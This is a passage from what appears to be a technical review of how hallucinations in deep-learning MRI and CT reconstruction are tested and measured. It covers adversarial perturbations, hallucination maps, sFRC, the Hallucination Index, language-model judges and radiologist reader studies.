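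A hospital would not have the unperturbed output for comparison. Buğday and colleagues therefore used a total variation reconstruction of the same data as the reference and computed PSNR, NRMSE and SSIM between it and the network's output. All three scores for perturbed and unperturbed scans overlapped almost completely. SSIM differed somewhat for the U-Net's brain images, but not enough to reliably distinguish perturbed scans from unperturbed ones. A likely reason is that total variation and a network produce different texture across the whole image, which affects these scores more than one small false structure does.

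Buğday and colleagues conclude that these networks are highly unstable and that ordinary noise can easily cause hallucinations. Their experiment supports the first claim better than the second, because they found every perturbation through a search instead of sampling ordinary noise. The experiment also does not show that networks are less stable than classical methods, because they did not attack total variation, a classical method. Their perturbations were roughly as large, relative to the data, as those of Genzel and colleagues, whose networks were much more stable. The noise that Genzel and colleagues added in training may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different networks and scan data.

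### What a failed search leaves open

A harmful perturbation may exist even if the search does not find one, because the error has many local peaks and the search may stop at a low one. The result also depends on what the search maximises. When Antun and colleagues measured AUTOMAP's error against its own unperturbed output instead of the true image, they found quite different artefacts.

Only a proof can set an upper limit. del Aguila Pla, Neumayer and Unser (2022), in *Stability of Image-Reconstruction Algorithms*, give such limits for several classical methods. For the method that minimises ½‖y − Ax‖² + λ‖x‖², a change in the data cannot change the image by more than

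max √σ / (σ + 2λ)

times as much, where the maximum is over the eigenvalues σ of AAᵀ. This factor is largest at σ = 2λ, so it never exceeds 1/(2√(2λ)), whatever the scanner. With λ = 0.005, for example, the method amplifies changes at most fivefold. A larger λ makes the method more stable but pulls the image further from the truth.

Stability does not rule out hallucinations either. A network that returned (5, 5) for every two-pixel scan would pass any perturbation test because its output never changes, but it would miss every lesion. A stable reconstruction can also cause errors in software that analyses it. Genzel and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise handwritten digits in reconstructed images, and small perturbations of the data made it fail even when the digit remained readable. This happened both when the images were reconstructed with total variation and when they were reconstructed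 by the networks.

### Ordinary random noise

Scanner noise resembles random noise more than any of these perturbations, so a tester should also add many random noise patterns of realistic strength. In the knee experiment by Genzel and colleagues, random noise raised the networks' errors by 0.09 to 0.14 points. The worst perturbations of the same size raised them 15 to 22 times as much, and the ratio was similar for total-variation reconstruction.

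A reconstruction method can amplify a particular perturbation far more than random noise because little of the noise lies along any one pattern in the data. Suppose that a method amplifies one of 10,000 patterns a hundredfold and leaves the others unchanged. A perturbation that follows this pattern changes the image by 100 times the perturbation's norm, whereas random noise typically changes it by about 1.4 times the noise's norm.

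Random noise can cause a visible error. In the first version of *The troublesome kernel*, from January 2020, Gottschling and colleagues tested the Deep MRI network with 100 Gaussian noise patterns and chose by eye the one that produced the largest artefact. They repeated this with 20 new patterns and then with a single one. The network introduced a false dark area into the image.

Choosing the worst of 100 noise patterns shows that harmful noise exists but not how common it is. If 1% of patterns caused the artefact, a batch of 100 would contain at least one of them 63% of the time, and a batch of 20 would do so 18% of the time. If 100 random patterns produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000 patterns without a failure, and the result would apply only to that image and that kind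 of noise.

### Worst cases without an attacker

Genzel and colleagues and Darestani and colleagues both point out that nobody is trying to sabotage an MRI scan. The searches in these studies also relied on full access to the network and ran separately for each image. By this argument, a hospital should care about random noise, which the networks trained by Genzel and colleagues handled well.

Some disturbances in a scanner are not random. Darestani and colleagues list coil failure, drift of the main magnetic field, badly adjusted gradients and patient movement. These affect many measurements in a coordinated way, so they could match a pattern the network is sensitive to more often than random noise does. Small differences in anatomy do the same, so an unstable network may reconstruct the images of two similar patients very differently. However, the search for worst-case changes rarely finds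 one that looks like a real anatomical difference, and none of these studies measured how often real disturbances come close to the worst case.

Searching for the perturbations that cause the worst errors is more useful for finding weaknesses than for estimating risk. If the search finds a perturbation that creates a false lesion, the developer can investigate that failure and test whether movement or a faulty coil also causes it. The size of the worst error is a poor guide to how many patients will be affected. To estimate that number, the developer needs to test the network with realistic disturbances and count the resulting errors.

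### Inserting small details

To test whether a network erases detail, a tester can add a small feature to a known image, simulate the scan and see whether the feature survives. Antun and colleagues inserted playing-card symbols and the letters "CAN U SEE IT". Ell 50 lost all of them, DAGAN blurred them badly and MRI-VN blurred them somewhat. Deep MRI recovered them from 25% of the data, although it had trained on 33% and its training images contained no text or symbols. AUTOMAP also preserved inserted details. Deep MRI and AUTOMAP were among the networks most sensitive to tiny perturbations, so passing the inserted-detail test does not predict passing a perturbation test.

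Darestani and colleagues ran the test systematically by moving a square of 3 by 3 pixels, filled with the brightest value in the image, to every position and measuring the error inside the square each time. VarNet and ℓ1 minimisation did worst in dark regions, while the other methods had weak spots elsewhere. A method that reconstructs an inserted feature well in one position may therefore fail in another.

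They also measured the error around real abnormalities in 22 knee images. VarNet had the lowest error, followed by the U-Net, ConvDecoder and ℓ1 minimisation, the same order as their whole-image scores. This is good evidence against the idea that networks achieve higher scores by reproducing small details less accurately. But the comparison uses averages for a few methods, and the method with the lowest average error can still erase a particular lesion. Pixel error also does not show whether a doctor would still recognise the abnormality.

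Testers who insert a detail into an image should compare the entire image with and without it, because measuring only the inserted region can miss damage nearby. Gottschling and colleagues added a bird and the letters "SIAM" to an image of ellipses and reconstructed it with a CT network trained on ellipses. The network washed out the additions and also distorted the ellipse directly above them.

Bright symbols with sharp edges are also easier to recover than a faint lesion with soft borders, so a convincing test needs details that match the disease in question in size, contrast and position. If a detail lies in the null space, it is lost because the scan did not measure it, not because the network removed it. A network that preserves every inserted detail may still add false ones to healthy images.

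### Changing the number of samples

More data should give a better image. To test this, Antun and colleagues kept each network's weights fixed, varied the share of data it received and measured PSNR. Only Deep MRI improved steadily with more samples. MRI-VN stopped improving, while DAGAN, Med 50 and Ell 50 got worse, with Ell 50 declining the most. AUTOMAP accepts only a fixed number of samples, so they could not test it this way.

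The likely reason is that a network learns to remove the streaks or overlaps that one sampling pattern causes. More samples make the crude image cleaner but also unlike those the network was trained on, so it may alter the image to remove artefacts that are no longer there. This matters because some scanners let the operator choose the acceleration for each scan. Antun and colleagues warn that a hospital might need hundreds of separately trained networks to cover every combination of settings.

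The layout of the samples matters as well as their number. Genzel and colleagues compared radial lines covering about 17% of k-space with parallel lines covering about 23%. Although the parallel pattern recorded more data, worst-case perturbations caused more visible line-shaped artefacts with it, both for a network and for total variation. They attribute this to the pattern, which leaves some vertical features of the image close to the null space. (The comparison is not exact, because the two experiments also used different versions of the knee data.)

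A steady rise in PSNR shows that the network can use additional data at the settings tested, but a gain across most of the image can hide a new error in a small area.

### Other scanners and other patients

The last test uses real images from outside the training set. Darestani and colleagues took methods trained or tuned on fastMRI knees and applied them to 18 knee scans from a Stanford collection. These scans were noisier because their slices were 0.6 mm thick instead of 3 mm. SSIM fell by a similar amount for all the methods. The same happened when they switched from knees to brains and vice versa.

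This is surprising, because ℓ1 minimisation learns nothing from the training images beyond a few settings. Its similar loss suggests that part of the drop occurred because the new images were harder to reconstruct, rather than because a learned prior was unsuitable. Another experiment supports this. They used a fifth method to select the 100 knee images with the lowest scores from a set of 995, and all four methods under test did worse on these images by about the same amount.

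Methods with equal losses in SSIM can still make different errors. When trained on knees and tested on brains, both VarNet and the U-Net left overlapping copies of the anatomy in some images. ℓ1 minimisation leaves such copies even without a shift, whereas ConvDecoder was more stable. The different k-space resolution of the Stanford scans also degraded VarNet's images until the researchers adjusted the data, a step that a hospital might not know it needed. None of these tests included a count of false structures like those Bhadra and colleagues found when they applied a U-Net trained on adults to children's brains.

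A hospital can run the same test on full scans from its own machines by deleting samples to imitate the fast scan. It should report results separately for each scanner, age group and relevant disease, because an average over all patients will mostly reflect the common cases. Even then, a good result applies only to the groups in the test set. If a disease affects one patient in a thousand, a random sample of 300 patients will include no cases about 74% of the time.

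## Comparing outputs with reference images

Stress tests produce hundreds or thousands of image pairs, each consisting of a network's output and the known image. Checking every pair by eye for structures that the network added or removed takes a long time. Most researchers instead compute one score for the whole image, usually PSNR or SSIM. A small false structure barely changes these scores, so several groups have designed measures specifically to detect such structures.

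### Why whole-image scores miss small errors

PSNR depends only on the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between output and reference over all pixels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(peak² / MSE).

An image of 320 by 320 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1 and a PSNR of 30 decibels has an MSE of 0.001, so the squared errors of its 102,400 pixels add up to 102.4. If the network adds a false lesion of ten pixels, each 0.2 too bright, the total rises by about 10 × 0.2² = 0.4, and the PSNR falls from 30 to 29.983. Making every pixel 0.002 too bright would raise the total by about as much, though nobody could see the change. Erasing a real lesion of the same size and contrast would also add about 0.4, because squaring discards the sign of the error.

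SSIM compares the two images in small windows and averages the scores. With windows of 7 by 7 pixels, about 90 windows would overlap the lesion. Even if the score dropped by 0.5 in all of them, the average would fall by only 0.0004.

Mai and colleagues made a similar calculation for a lacunar infarct, a small stroke deep in the brain. Under their error model, erasing a 100-cubic-millimetre infarct changes the PSNR of the whole scan by about 0.03 decibels. Only 18 of the 263 studies in their review included both this kind of score and readers' assessments of the same data, so there is little evidence on how well the scores match what a radiologist sees.

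A hallucinated image can score better than a correct one. Kim and colleagues compared hallucinated outputs of diffusion models with correct but slightly blurred images, using brain tumour scans and pictures of industrial parts. The hallucinated outputs scored better on PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS (which compares features that a pretrained network extracts from the output and the reference). Some images with false structures also scored well in the fastMRI challenge.

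Computing the error only within a small region avoids the dilution, but the tester has to know which region to check. In a patch of 20 by 20 pixels with the same background error as before, the squared background errors add up to 0.4, so the false lesion doubles the total and lowers the local PSNR by 3 decibels.

Another option is a model observer, a program that tries to detect a specified lesion in the reconstructions. Its success rate is the quality score. Mai and colleagues argue for this approach because it responds to local changes that an average hides, but none of the 263 studies had used it. They suggest this is because a model observer needs an exact description of the lesion and of the background statistics, both of which are hard to specify for learned reconstruction. Kc and colleagues add that such a test covers only the chosen lesion, whereas hallucinations are varied and often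 unpredictable.

### Hallucination maps

Subtracting the reference from the output gives an error map, which shows where the two differ but not why. Bhadra and colleagues designed hallucination maps to show only the errors that come from the prior.

They start from the singular value decomposition of A, which treats the scanner as a set of separate channels. Channel k records the strength of one image pattern u_k with gain σ_k and stores it as a data pattern v_k. Dividing by the gains recovers the image patterns, but a gain of 0.01 means amplifying the noise a hundredfold. Bhadra and colleagues therefore use only the P channels with the largest gains, which gives the truncated pseudoinverse

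A_P⁺ = Σ (1/σ_k) u_k v_kᴴ, summed over k = 1, …, P.

Applying it to the data gives A_P⁺y, an estimate that uses no prior. Any image x then splits into a measurable part, A_P⁺Ax, and a null-space part, x_null = x − A_P⁺Ax, which also includes the patterns that the scanner records too weakly to use. For a reconstruction x̂, the two maps are

- measurement map: A_P⁺Ax̂ − A_P⁺y;
- null-space map: x̂_null − x_null, set to zero wherever x̂_null is zero.

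The measurement map requires only the data, while the null-space map requires the true image. In simulated single-coil MRI, it is easy to split an image into its measurable and null-space parts, because the measurable part consists of the k-space samples the scanner recorded and the null-space part is the rest.

Under the rule about zeros, an image made without a prior has no null-space hallucinations, but the rule can also hide an erased lesion. In the two-pixel example, if the patient has the lesion, (9, 1), and the output is (5, 5), the output's null-space part is (0, 0) and the map is empty. The opposite error, a false lesion in a healthy patient, gives a map of (4, −4). Exact zeros are rare in real images, however, and even the average output, (5.4, 4.6), gives a map of (−3.6, 3.6) for the patient with the lesion.

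A raw map contains a lot of harmless texture. To pick out coherent structures, Bhadra and colleagues smoothed the map, kept the pixels above the 95th percentile and discarded regions of fewer than 100 pixels. This rule selects up to about 5% of the pixels in every image, however accurate the reconstruction is, so the flagged area is not a hallucination rate. The rule may also discard a very small lesion. Bhadra and colleagues present it only as a simple example, and they compared methods by the SSIM inside the flagged regions rather than by the flagged area. The table gives the median SSIMs for the networks and scans described earlier, with the U-Net trained only on adults.

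| Method | Adult scans | Children's scans |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Total variation | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Deep image prior | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The U-Net did best on the familiar adult images, but deep image prior did slightly better on the children's images. The figures for each method come from its own flagged regions, where it did badly, so they may compare different parts of the anatomy. The flagged regions clustered in similar places across patients, while regions flagged in ordinary error maps were more scattered.

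These maps are hard to produce. The tester must know A, but Kc and colleagues point out that developers often lack the scanner details needed to build it. Decomposing A can also be impractical, because a full set of image patterns for a 512 by 512 pixel CT image contains about 69 billion numbers, or some 275 gigabytes at four bytes each. Bhadra and colleagues list iterative, randomised and learned shortcuts. The null-space map also requires a true image. A threshold that works for one scanner or task may not work for another.

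### Scanning Fourier ring correlation

Kc and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration developed scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC), a test that does not require A. It compares each small patch of the output with the same patch of the reference, one level of detail at a time. The test relies on the observation that hallucinations viewers miss are usually small and tend to appear at intermediate spatial frequencies. Broad shapes match the reference in almost any reconstruction, and the finest details differ even between two full scans of the same person because they are mostly noise.

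Let F₁ and F₂ be the Fourier transforms of the two patches. Frequencies at the same distance from zero form a ring, and for each ring the software computes

FRC = Σ F₁(q) F₂*(q) / √(Σ |F₁(q)|² · Σ |F₂(q)|²),

where the sums run over the frequencies q in the ring and the asterisk marks the complex conjugate. The value is 1 if the patches match at that level of detail and near 0 if they are unrelated. It usually falls as the detail becomes finer.

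Two thresholds turn this curve into a decision. The correlation threshold, Y, determines how far the curve may fall before the patches no longer count as matching. The frequency at which it crosses Y shows how fine a detail the patches still share. If this crossing frequency is at or below the hallucination threshold, h, the software flags the patch. The full procedure is as follows:

- choose a patch size and a value of Y suited to the scanner's resolution;
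- compute the crossing frequency for every patch in which experts have marked a hallucination;
- set h just above the highest of these frequencies;
- scan the test images and flag every patch whose crossing frequency is at or below h.

A higher h flags more patches, including more false alarms. Setting h this way catches every marked patch in the tuning images but does not limit false alarms.

The FRC also doesn't detect a uniform change in contrast, because multiplying all of F₁ by a constant leaves the result unchanged. If a lesion is the only structure in a patch, a noise-free output that shows it at a tenth of its contrast still has an FRC of 1. Squared-error training produces this kind of fading when a lesion is rare.

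### What sFRC found in CT and MRI

For CT, Kc and colleagues tested SRGAN and SR-WGAN, two adversarially trained networks that enlarge coarse images fourfold. Both were trained on scans of six patients made with a smooth kernel, a reconstruction filter that suppresses noise. The test patient's scan was reconstructed with this kernel and with a sharp one, which the networks had not seen. The researchers marked false plaque-like spots, indentations and distortions in five images. They chose patches of 64 by 64 pixels because patches 96 or more pixels wide diluted the errors and patches 32 or fewer pixels wide raised too many false alarms. With Y = 0.5, tuning gave h = 0.35 cycles per millimetre, which they relaxed to 0.33. An unflagged patch therefore agrees with the reference on patterns that repeat about every 3 millimetres or more.

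The test set had 188 images of 64 patches each, or 12,032 patches per kernel. Bicubic interpolation, which involves no learning, served as a comparison.

| Method | Kernel | PSNR | SSIM | Flagged patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic | smooth | 33.85 | 0.904 | 36.8% |
| SRGAN | smooth | 36.74 | 0.945 | 451 (3.7%) |
| SR-WGAN | smooth | 39.93 | 0.970 | 502 (4.2%) |
| Bicubic | sharp | 32.86 | 0.818 | 39.0% |
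| SRGAN | sharp | 33.72 | 0.860 | 787 (6.5%) |
| SR-WGAN | sharp | 36.05 | 0.878 | 901 (7.5%) |

SR-WGAN had better PSNR and SSIM than SRGAN with both kernels, yet sFRC flagged more of SR-WGAN's patches. Kc and colleagues acknowledge that the extra flags could be false alarms, since they had tuned the thresholds on SRGAN. They also found errors unlike those they had marked. In one image, SRGAN made some fat look as dark as air, which could mislead a radiologist because even a little air in the wrong place can be a warning sign.

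Both networks did worse on the unfamiliar sharp images, as Kc and colleagues expected. But the sharp images also contain more fine detail to get wrong. The rate for bicubic interpolation rose by 2.2 percentage points, almost as much as the 2.8 points for SRGAN, so unfamiliarity may explain only part of the increase.

The bicubic rows also show that a flagged patch does not always contain a hallucination. Bicubic interpolation mostly blurs, yet sFRC flagged more than a third of its patches. Kc and colleagues found that ordinary artefacts such as streaks and distortion triggered the test almost everywhere, and they recommend PSNR, SSIM or a whole-image comparison for visible errors from conventional methods.

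All the CT test images and the five tuning images came from the same patient. Neighbouring slices show the same organs, so the 12,032 patches are far from independent, and the percentages are weak evidence of how often other patients would be affected. Nobody labelled all the patches, so the rates of missed hallucinations and false alarms are unknown. The test missed some hallucinations in one slice, probably because patch borders divided them, but detected them in nearby slices, so Kc and colleagues advise testing whole stacks of images.

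For MRI, they reused five of the children's scans from Bhadra and colleagues' study, one for tuning and four for testing. They chose the thresholds so that the flagged patches overlapped with the hallucination map on the tuning image.

| Reconstruction | Share of data | PSNR | Flagged, of 196 patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse Fourier transform | nearly all | 30.54 | 2 |
| Inverse Fourier transform | 1/2 | 29.23 | 22 |
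| Inverse Fourier transform | 1/3 | 27.67 | 60 |
| U-Net | 1/3 | 28.18 | 43 |
| Total variation | 1/3 | 28.13 | 42 |

With a third of the data, the U-Net and total variation reduced the number of flags, but both still had about twice as many as a plain transform of half the data. On the test images, the flagged patches largely overlapped with the hallucination maps, as expected from the tuning. However, sFRC detected that the U-Net had removed a fold of the brain, which the map missed. In a total variation image, the map showed damage to the fornices, two bundles of nerve fibres, that sFRC missed. Both methods missed another area with distorted folds and thickened grey matter. A medical officer who reviewed the flagged patches found some kind of anomaly in the great majority.

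In a third experiment, an unrolled network called PAIL reconstructed a CT image from 36 viewing angles, and sFRC's findings depended heavily on its settings. With h = 0.33 and patches of 64 pixels, sFRC flagged nothing. With h = 0.50 and patches of 48 pixels, it flagged several regions, and the medical officer confirmed errors there, including a smoothed bowel wall and false dark bands. A report that sFRC found no hallucinations therefore means little unless it also gives the thresholds. Kc and colleagues propose plotting the flagged share against h instead of choosing one value, but they have not yet validated these curves against expert labels.

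### The Hallucination Index

Tivnan and colleagues compare distributions of images instead of single images. They take one true image, simulate many noisy measurements of it and reconstruct each one, which gives a distribution p. The reference distribution q contains the same true image with noise added, so that it looks as noisy as the reconstructions but involves no learned model. The Hallucination Index is the Hellinger distance between the two:

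H = √(1 − ∫ √(p(x) q(x)) dx).

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. To compute it, Tivnan and colleagues approximate both as Gaussian. If they have the same independent noise of standard deviation s in every pixel and their averages differ by an image b, the formula becomes

H = √(1 − exp(−‖b‖² / 8s²)).

For the false ten-pixel lesion, ‖b‖² = 0.4. If the lesion appears in every reconstruction, H is 0.65 when s = 0.3 and 0.997 when s = 0.1. As the noise approaches zero, H approaches 1 for any error, however small. Tivnan and colleagues acknowledge that a model described as producing noiseless images always scores 100%.

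Tivnan and colleagues tested the index on electron microscope images of brain tissue, using 64 noise patterns for each true image. Their diffusion model starts from the noisy measurement and can stop at any stage. Cleaner measurements lowered both the squared error and the index, whereas more denoising steps lowered the squared error but raised the index. They conclude that more aggressive denoising causes more hallucination. Their error images show more structured patterns after more steps, but part of the rise in the index comes from its formula, which gives the same false lesion a higher value when less noise surrounds it.

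Kc and colleagues object that one number for a whole image cannot reveal a local error. The simplified formula supports this objection because it depends on b only through its norm, so making every pixel 0.002 too bright gives almost the same index as the false lesion. They also see no clinically meaningful cut-off. In their MRI experiment, the Hellinger distance was 0.230 for the U-Net and 0.264 for the transform of nearly all the data, so the distance wrongly ranks the U-Net as better. However, under Tivnan and colleagues' definition, images made without a learned model have no hallucinations, so this comparison seems to test the distance more than the index.

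The index also needs a suitable q, which Tivnan and colleagues took from the noise-adding process of their own diffusion model. An earlier version of the DREAM report, *On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging* (2025), describes how to extend the index to other methods. For PET, the tester would estimate the noise level of the network's output and add noise to a high-quality reference until its noise level matches.

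### Scoring by language models

Researchers have begun using AI models that accept both images and text to judge hallucinations in photographs. In *Hallucination Score*, Ren and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o a coarse photograph, a network's enlarged version and the true image, and asked it to rate the enlarged version from 1 (severe hallucination) to 5 (little or none) and explain the rating. Eleven people rated 276 images of the same kind. GPT-4o's ratings differed from the average human rating by about as much as individual people's ratings did. Across outputs from four networks, its ratings had only weak rank correlations with squared error (0.25) and SSIM (0.22).

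A single rating does not show how much each error contributed. Ryou, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *VHA*, have a model list what is visible in each image and write a question with a short answer about each item, such as the text on a sign or the texture of a wall. They then measure how much an image I raises the average log-probability ℓ of an answer a to a question q:

s(I) = ℓ(a | I, q) − ℓ(a | q).

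The network has removed or changed something if an answer drawn from the true image loses support in the output, and it has added something if an answer drawn from the output lacks support in the true image. The VHA score is the sum of the average loss of support in each direction. A smaller network, VHA+, learns to predict this score directly from a pair of images.

To test the scores, Ryou and colleagues had 200 people rate 540 enlarged photographs, made by six methods from 90 originals. Each score's rank correlation with the average human rating was as follows.

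| Score | Correlation |
|---|---|
| SSIM | 0.010 |
| PSNR | 0.162 |
| Ren and colleagues' prompt | 0.543 |
| VHA | 0.618 |
| VHA+ | 0.659 |

SSIM was useless for this purpose. The third row comes from running the prompt on the smaller model that Ryou and colleagues used for VHA, not on GPT-4o.

Developers already use such ratings to compare products. In *Detail Continuation over a Trustworthy Coarse Scale for Autoregressive Super-Resolution* (2026), four methods received average ratings from 2.93 to 3.31 on a set of 100 images, and the new method ranked first. Differences this small are hard to interpret without knowing how much the judge's ratings vary.

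These scores may not transfer to medical scans. Ren and colleagues count a false detail as a hallucination only to the extent that a viewer would recognise it as out of place. That is reasonable for everyday photographs, but in a scan the most dangerous errors look normal. A judge would also need to identify which small differences matter to a radiologist, and neither study tested that.

### Planting known hallucinations

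Kim and colleagues built their benchmark from deliberately generated errors because human ratings are expensive and inconsistent. Their HalluGen software modifies diffusion posterior sampling within small patches. It reverses the measurement correction inside a patch to make an error that contradicts the data, or keeps the correction but pushes the patch away from the true image to make an error that agrees with the data. For each of 1,450 brain MRI slices, they produced an ordinary reconstruction and one with each type of error, for a total of 4,350 images. Two experts did no better than chance at telling the altered images from ordinary reconstructions, with an accuracy of 50.5%.

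Kim and colleagues then tested how well common scores detect the planted errors. They report the AUC, the probability that a score ranks a random hallucinated image as worse than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. For the last column, they labelled 300 outputs of ordinary restoration networks by hand.

| Score | Planted, contradicts the data | Planted, agrees with the data | Real outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
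| PSNR | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| SSIM | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Multi-scale SSIM | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
| LPIPS | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| SHAFE with ResNet-50 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| SHAFE with MedSAM | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| SHAFE with DINOv3 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Multi-scale SSIM, which computes SSIM at several resolutions, did well on errors that were inconsistent with the data, but for errors consistent with the data, it scored the hallucinated image higher about 79% of the time.

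Kim and colleagues' own score, SHAFE, uses a pretrained network to compute a distance δ_i between the features of each output patch and the matching reference patch, then takes a weighted average with weights proportional to exp(δ_i/τ). A small τ gives the worst patches most of the weight. If 99 patches have a distance of 0.1 and one has a distance of 0.9, the plain average is 0.108, barely above the 0.1 for an image without the bad patch. With τ = 0.1, the weighted average is 0.87. The hallucination score that Li and colleagues used for galaxy images also reduces the influence of small errors.

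Even at the best threshold for the planted errors, the DINOv3 version of SHAFE missed 30% of the hallucinated images and flagged 26% of the clean ones. On real outputs, the choice of pretrained network made a large difference, and the ResNet-50 version did no better than PSNR.

The benchmark's supposedly clean images are ordinary diffusion reconstructions, which may contain unplanned hallucinations labelled as correct. HalluGen also has difficulty creating convincing errors in smooth regions, and its dataset covers only simulated low-field brain MRI. Datasets with errors planted in other ways would help to show whether a detector has learned to recognize only one generator's errors. Buğday and colleagues suggest that their adversarial perturbations could be used to create such a dataset for MRI.

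### When the reference is wrong

In most of these comparisons, the "true" image is itself a reconstruction, and it contains noise even when made from complete data. Mai and colleagues list dependence on the reference as one reason standard scores can miss errors. If the noise in the reference has a standard deviation of 3% of the peak brightness, a perfect output has a PSNR of only about 30.5 decibels. A network that reproduces some of that noise can score higher than one that shows the patient correctly.

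The reference can also hide a hallucination. If the patient moved during the full scan, or the software used a wrong forward operator, the same false structure may appear in both the reference and the network's output, so comparing them will not reveal it. Conversely, if noise obscures a faint lesion in the reference and the network recovers it, the lesion may be mistaken for a hallucination.

Simulations avoid some of these problems because the tester knows the original object, but that object may contain details that no scanner could record. *Standardized Images and Evaluation Metrics for Tomography* (2026) therefore recommends using several references rather than one. One of these is an "ideal" image, the best possible reconstruction under perfect conditions, which the paper recommends for judging reconstruction methods. The choice of reference also matters for real scans. The smooth and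 sharp CT images in Kc and colleagues' study showed the same patient and were both legitimate references, but they differed in the fine detail that sFRC's results depend on.

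## What expert readers find in reconstructed scans

An image-quality score can measure how far an image departs from its reference, but a radiologist has to judge whether the difference would change a diagnosis. Radiologists have found false and missing structures in images that scored well, but they have also found that some networks make small lesions easier to see. These findings depend heavily on what the researchers compared the images with and what they asked the radiologists to do.

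### The fastMRI challenge

Muckley and colleagues ran the 2020 challenge in three tracks. Two used brain scans from Siemens machines, at acceleration factors of 4 and 8. The Transfer track used scans from GE and Philips machines at an acceleration factor of 4, but entrants could train their networks only on the Siemens data. Eight groups submitted 19 entries. The organisers held back 894 full scans and used SSIM to choose three finalists in each track.

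Six radiologists with 9 to 16 years of experience then ranked the finalists on 18 scans, six per track. A neuroradiologist had chosen scans that showed tumours, strokes, the effects of surgery and normal ageing, with subtler disease in the fourfold track than in the eightfold one. The readers did not know which team had produced each image. They used the full scan as a reference and ranked the images by how well they showed the disease. Rankings in the 2019 challenge had been based on overall image quality. The readers also rated artefacts and sharpness from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), where a 3 meant the fault would affect diagnosis.

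| Track | Team | Average SSIM | Average rank | Artefacts | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | AIRS Medical | 0.964 | 1.36 | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Fourfold | ATB | 0.960 | 2.22 | 1.75 | 1.97 |
| Fourfold | Neurospin | 0.959 | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| Eightfold | AIRS Medical | 0.952 | 1.28 | 1.67 | 1.89 |
| Eightfold | ATB | 0.944 | 2.28 | 1.92 | 2.56 |
| Eightfold | Neurospin | 0.942 | 2.25 | 1.86 | 2.72 |
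| Transfer | AIRS Medical | 0.940 | 1.11 | 1.42 | 1.83 |
| Transfer | MRRecon | 0.930 | 1.97 | 1.61 | 2.41 |
| Transfer | ResoNNance | 0.913 | 2.78 | 3.08 | 2.86 |

In 16 of the 18 cases, the radiologists gave their best rating to the image with the highest SSIM. This is limited support for SSIM. AIRS Medical led on every measure in the table, so the two rankings were unlikely to differ on first place. Neurospin and ATB had close SSIM scores, and the readers reversed their order, placing Neurospin slightly ahead. The readers also disagreed with one another. Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for no agreement, averaged 0.46 in the fourfold track, 0.39 in the eightfold track and 0.78 in the Transfer track.

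Muckley and colleagues show a hallucination from each track. At fourfold acceleration, Neurospin's reconstruction contained a false blood vessel, possibly because surgical staples had disturbed the magnetic field. At eightfold acceleration, ATB's network added a bright line that looked like a cleft filled with cerebrospinal fluid and blurred the edges of a tumour. In the Transfer track, ResoNNance's network added a false fold or prominent vessel. ATB's network also produced false vessels near a field disturbance at fourfold acceleration, in a scan where Neurospin's did the same. The disturbed signal probably triggered these errors, since both networks made them.

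These images had high SSIM scores, but a harmless change could lower the score substantially. One team, HungryGrads, made the air around the head almost black, while the reference images contained noise there. This lowered its SSIM by about 0.3, although radiologists do not use the air for diagnosis.

Several radiologists said they would accept none of the images in the eightfold and Transfer tracks. Nobody counted the hallucinations, so the challenge shows that leading networks produced them but not how often. The readers could also check each suspicious vessel against the full scan, which they would not have in a clinic. The organisers made the fast scans by deleting data from full ones, and they advise testing the methods on scans that are actually recorded faster before using them on patients.

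### A commercial product

Hospitals already use Deep Resolve Boost, a Siemens product, to shorten MRI scans. In *Deep Resolve Boost in 2D MRI for Neuroradiology*, published in the *American Journal of Neuroradiology*, Hakim, Rohner and colleagues compared the product's accelerated brain images with standard ones. According to the main results, as quoted by Iagaru and colleagues, image quality was at least as good as in the standard scans in 95.7% of sequences (a sequence is a series of images with a particular contrast). But new artefacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences, and artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3%.

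If both percentages refer to the same set of sequences, at least 80.5% had a new artefact but no drop in rated quality. Like SSIM, a quality rating covers the whole image, so less noise and sharper edges can outweigh a small fault in the brainstem, where Hakim and colleagues often found new artefacts. They also found that the accelerated images showed the outlines of the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum less clearly.

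Iagaru and colleagues cite these results as evidence that hallucinations are not rare in MRI, but the 84.8% figure does not establish this because it includes every new artefact, even any that a radiologist would recognise as a fault of the scan. The best evidence of hallucination comes from two patients whose accelerated images had slightly better overall quality but contained new signal changes in the temporal lobes that could be mistaken for disease. Other images from the same examinations, including high-resolution 3D ones, showed no lesions there.

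A convincing false lesion may come from the measurements rather than the network. Haller et al. (2025), in *The current status of AI accelerated MRI techniques in clinical use*, show an accelerated scan of the lower spine with uneven signal inside the spinal canal, which could be mistaken for a tumour. A standard scan several days later was normal. They suggest that the shorter scan changed the timing of the measurement, which altered the brightness of the moving fluid. If so, a conventional reconstruction of the same data would show the false lesion too.

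Researchers can separate these causes by producing three sets of images: the standard scan, the fast scan reconstructed conventionally, and the same fast scan reconstructed by the network. A false structure that appears only in the third set comes from the network. If it appears in both fast versions, the likely cause is the faster acquisition or something that happened during it, such as movement. However, the conventional reconstruction of a fast scan can be too noisy to show whether the structure is there.

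### Sharper prostate scans, but fewer cancers found

van Lohuizen, Roest and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI*, used a design close to this one. They collected scans of 1,535 men from three Dutch hospitals. Expert radiologists had marked lesions that were likely to be significant cancers, and about 48% of the men had at least one. The researchers simulated scans at acceleration factors of 4 and 8 and reconstructed them twice, once with a plain inverse Fourier transform and once with a U-Net that they had trained to maximise SSIM.

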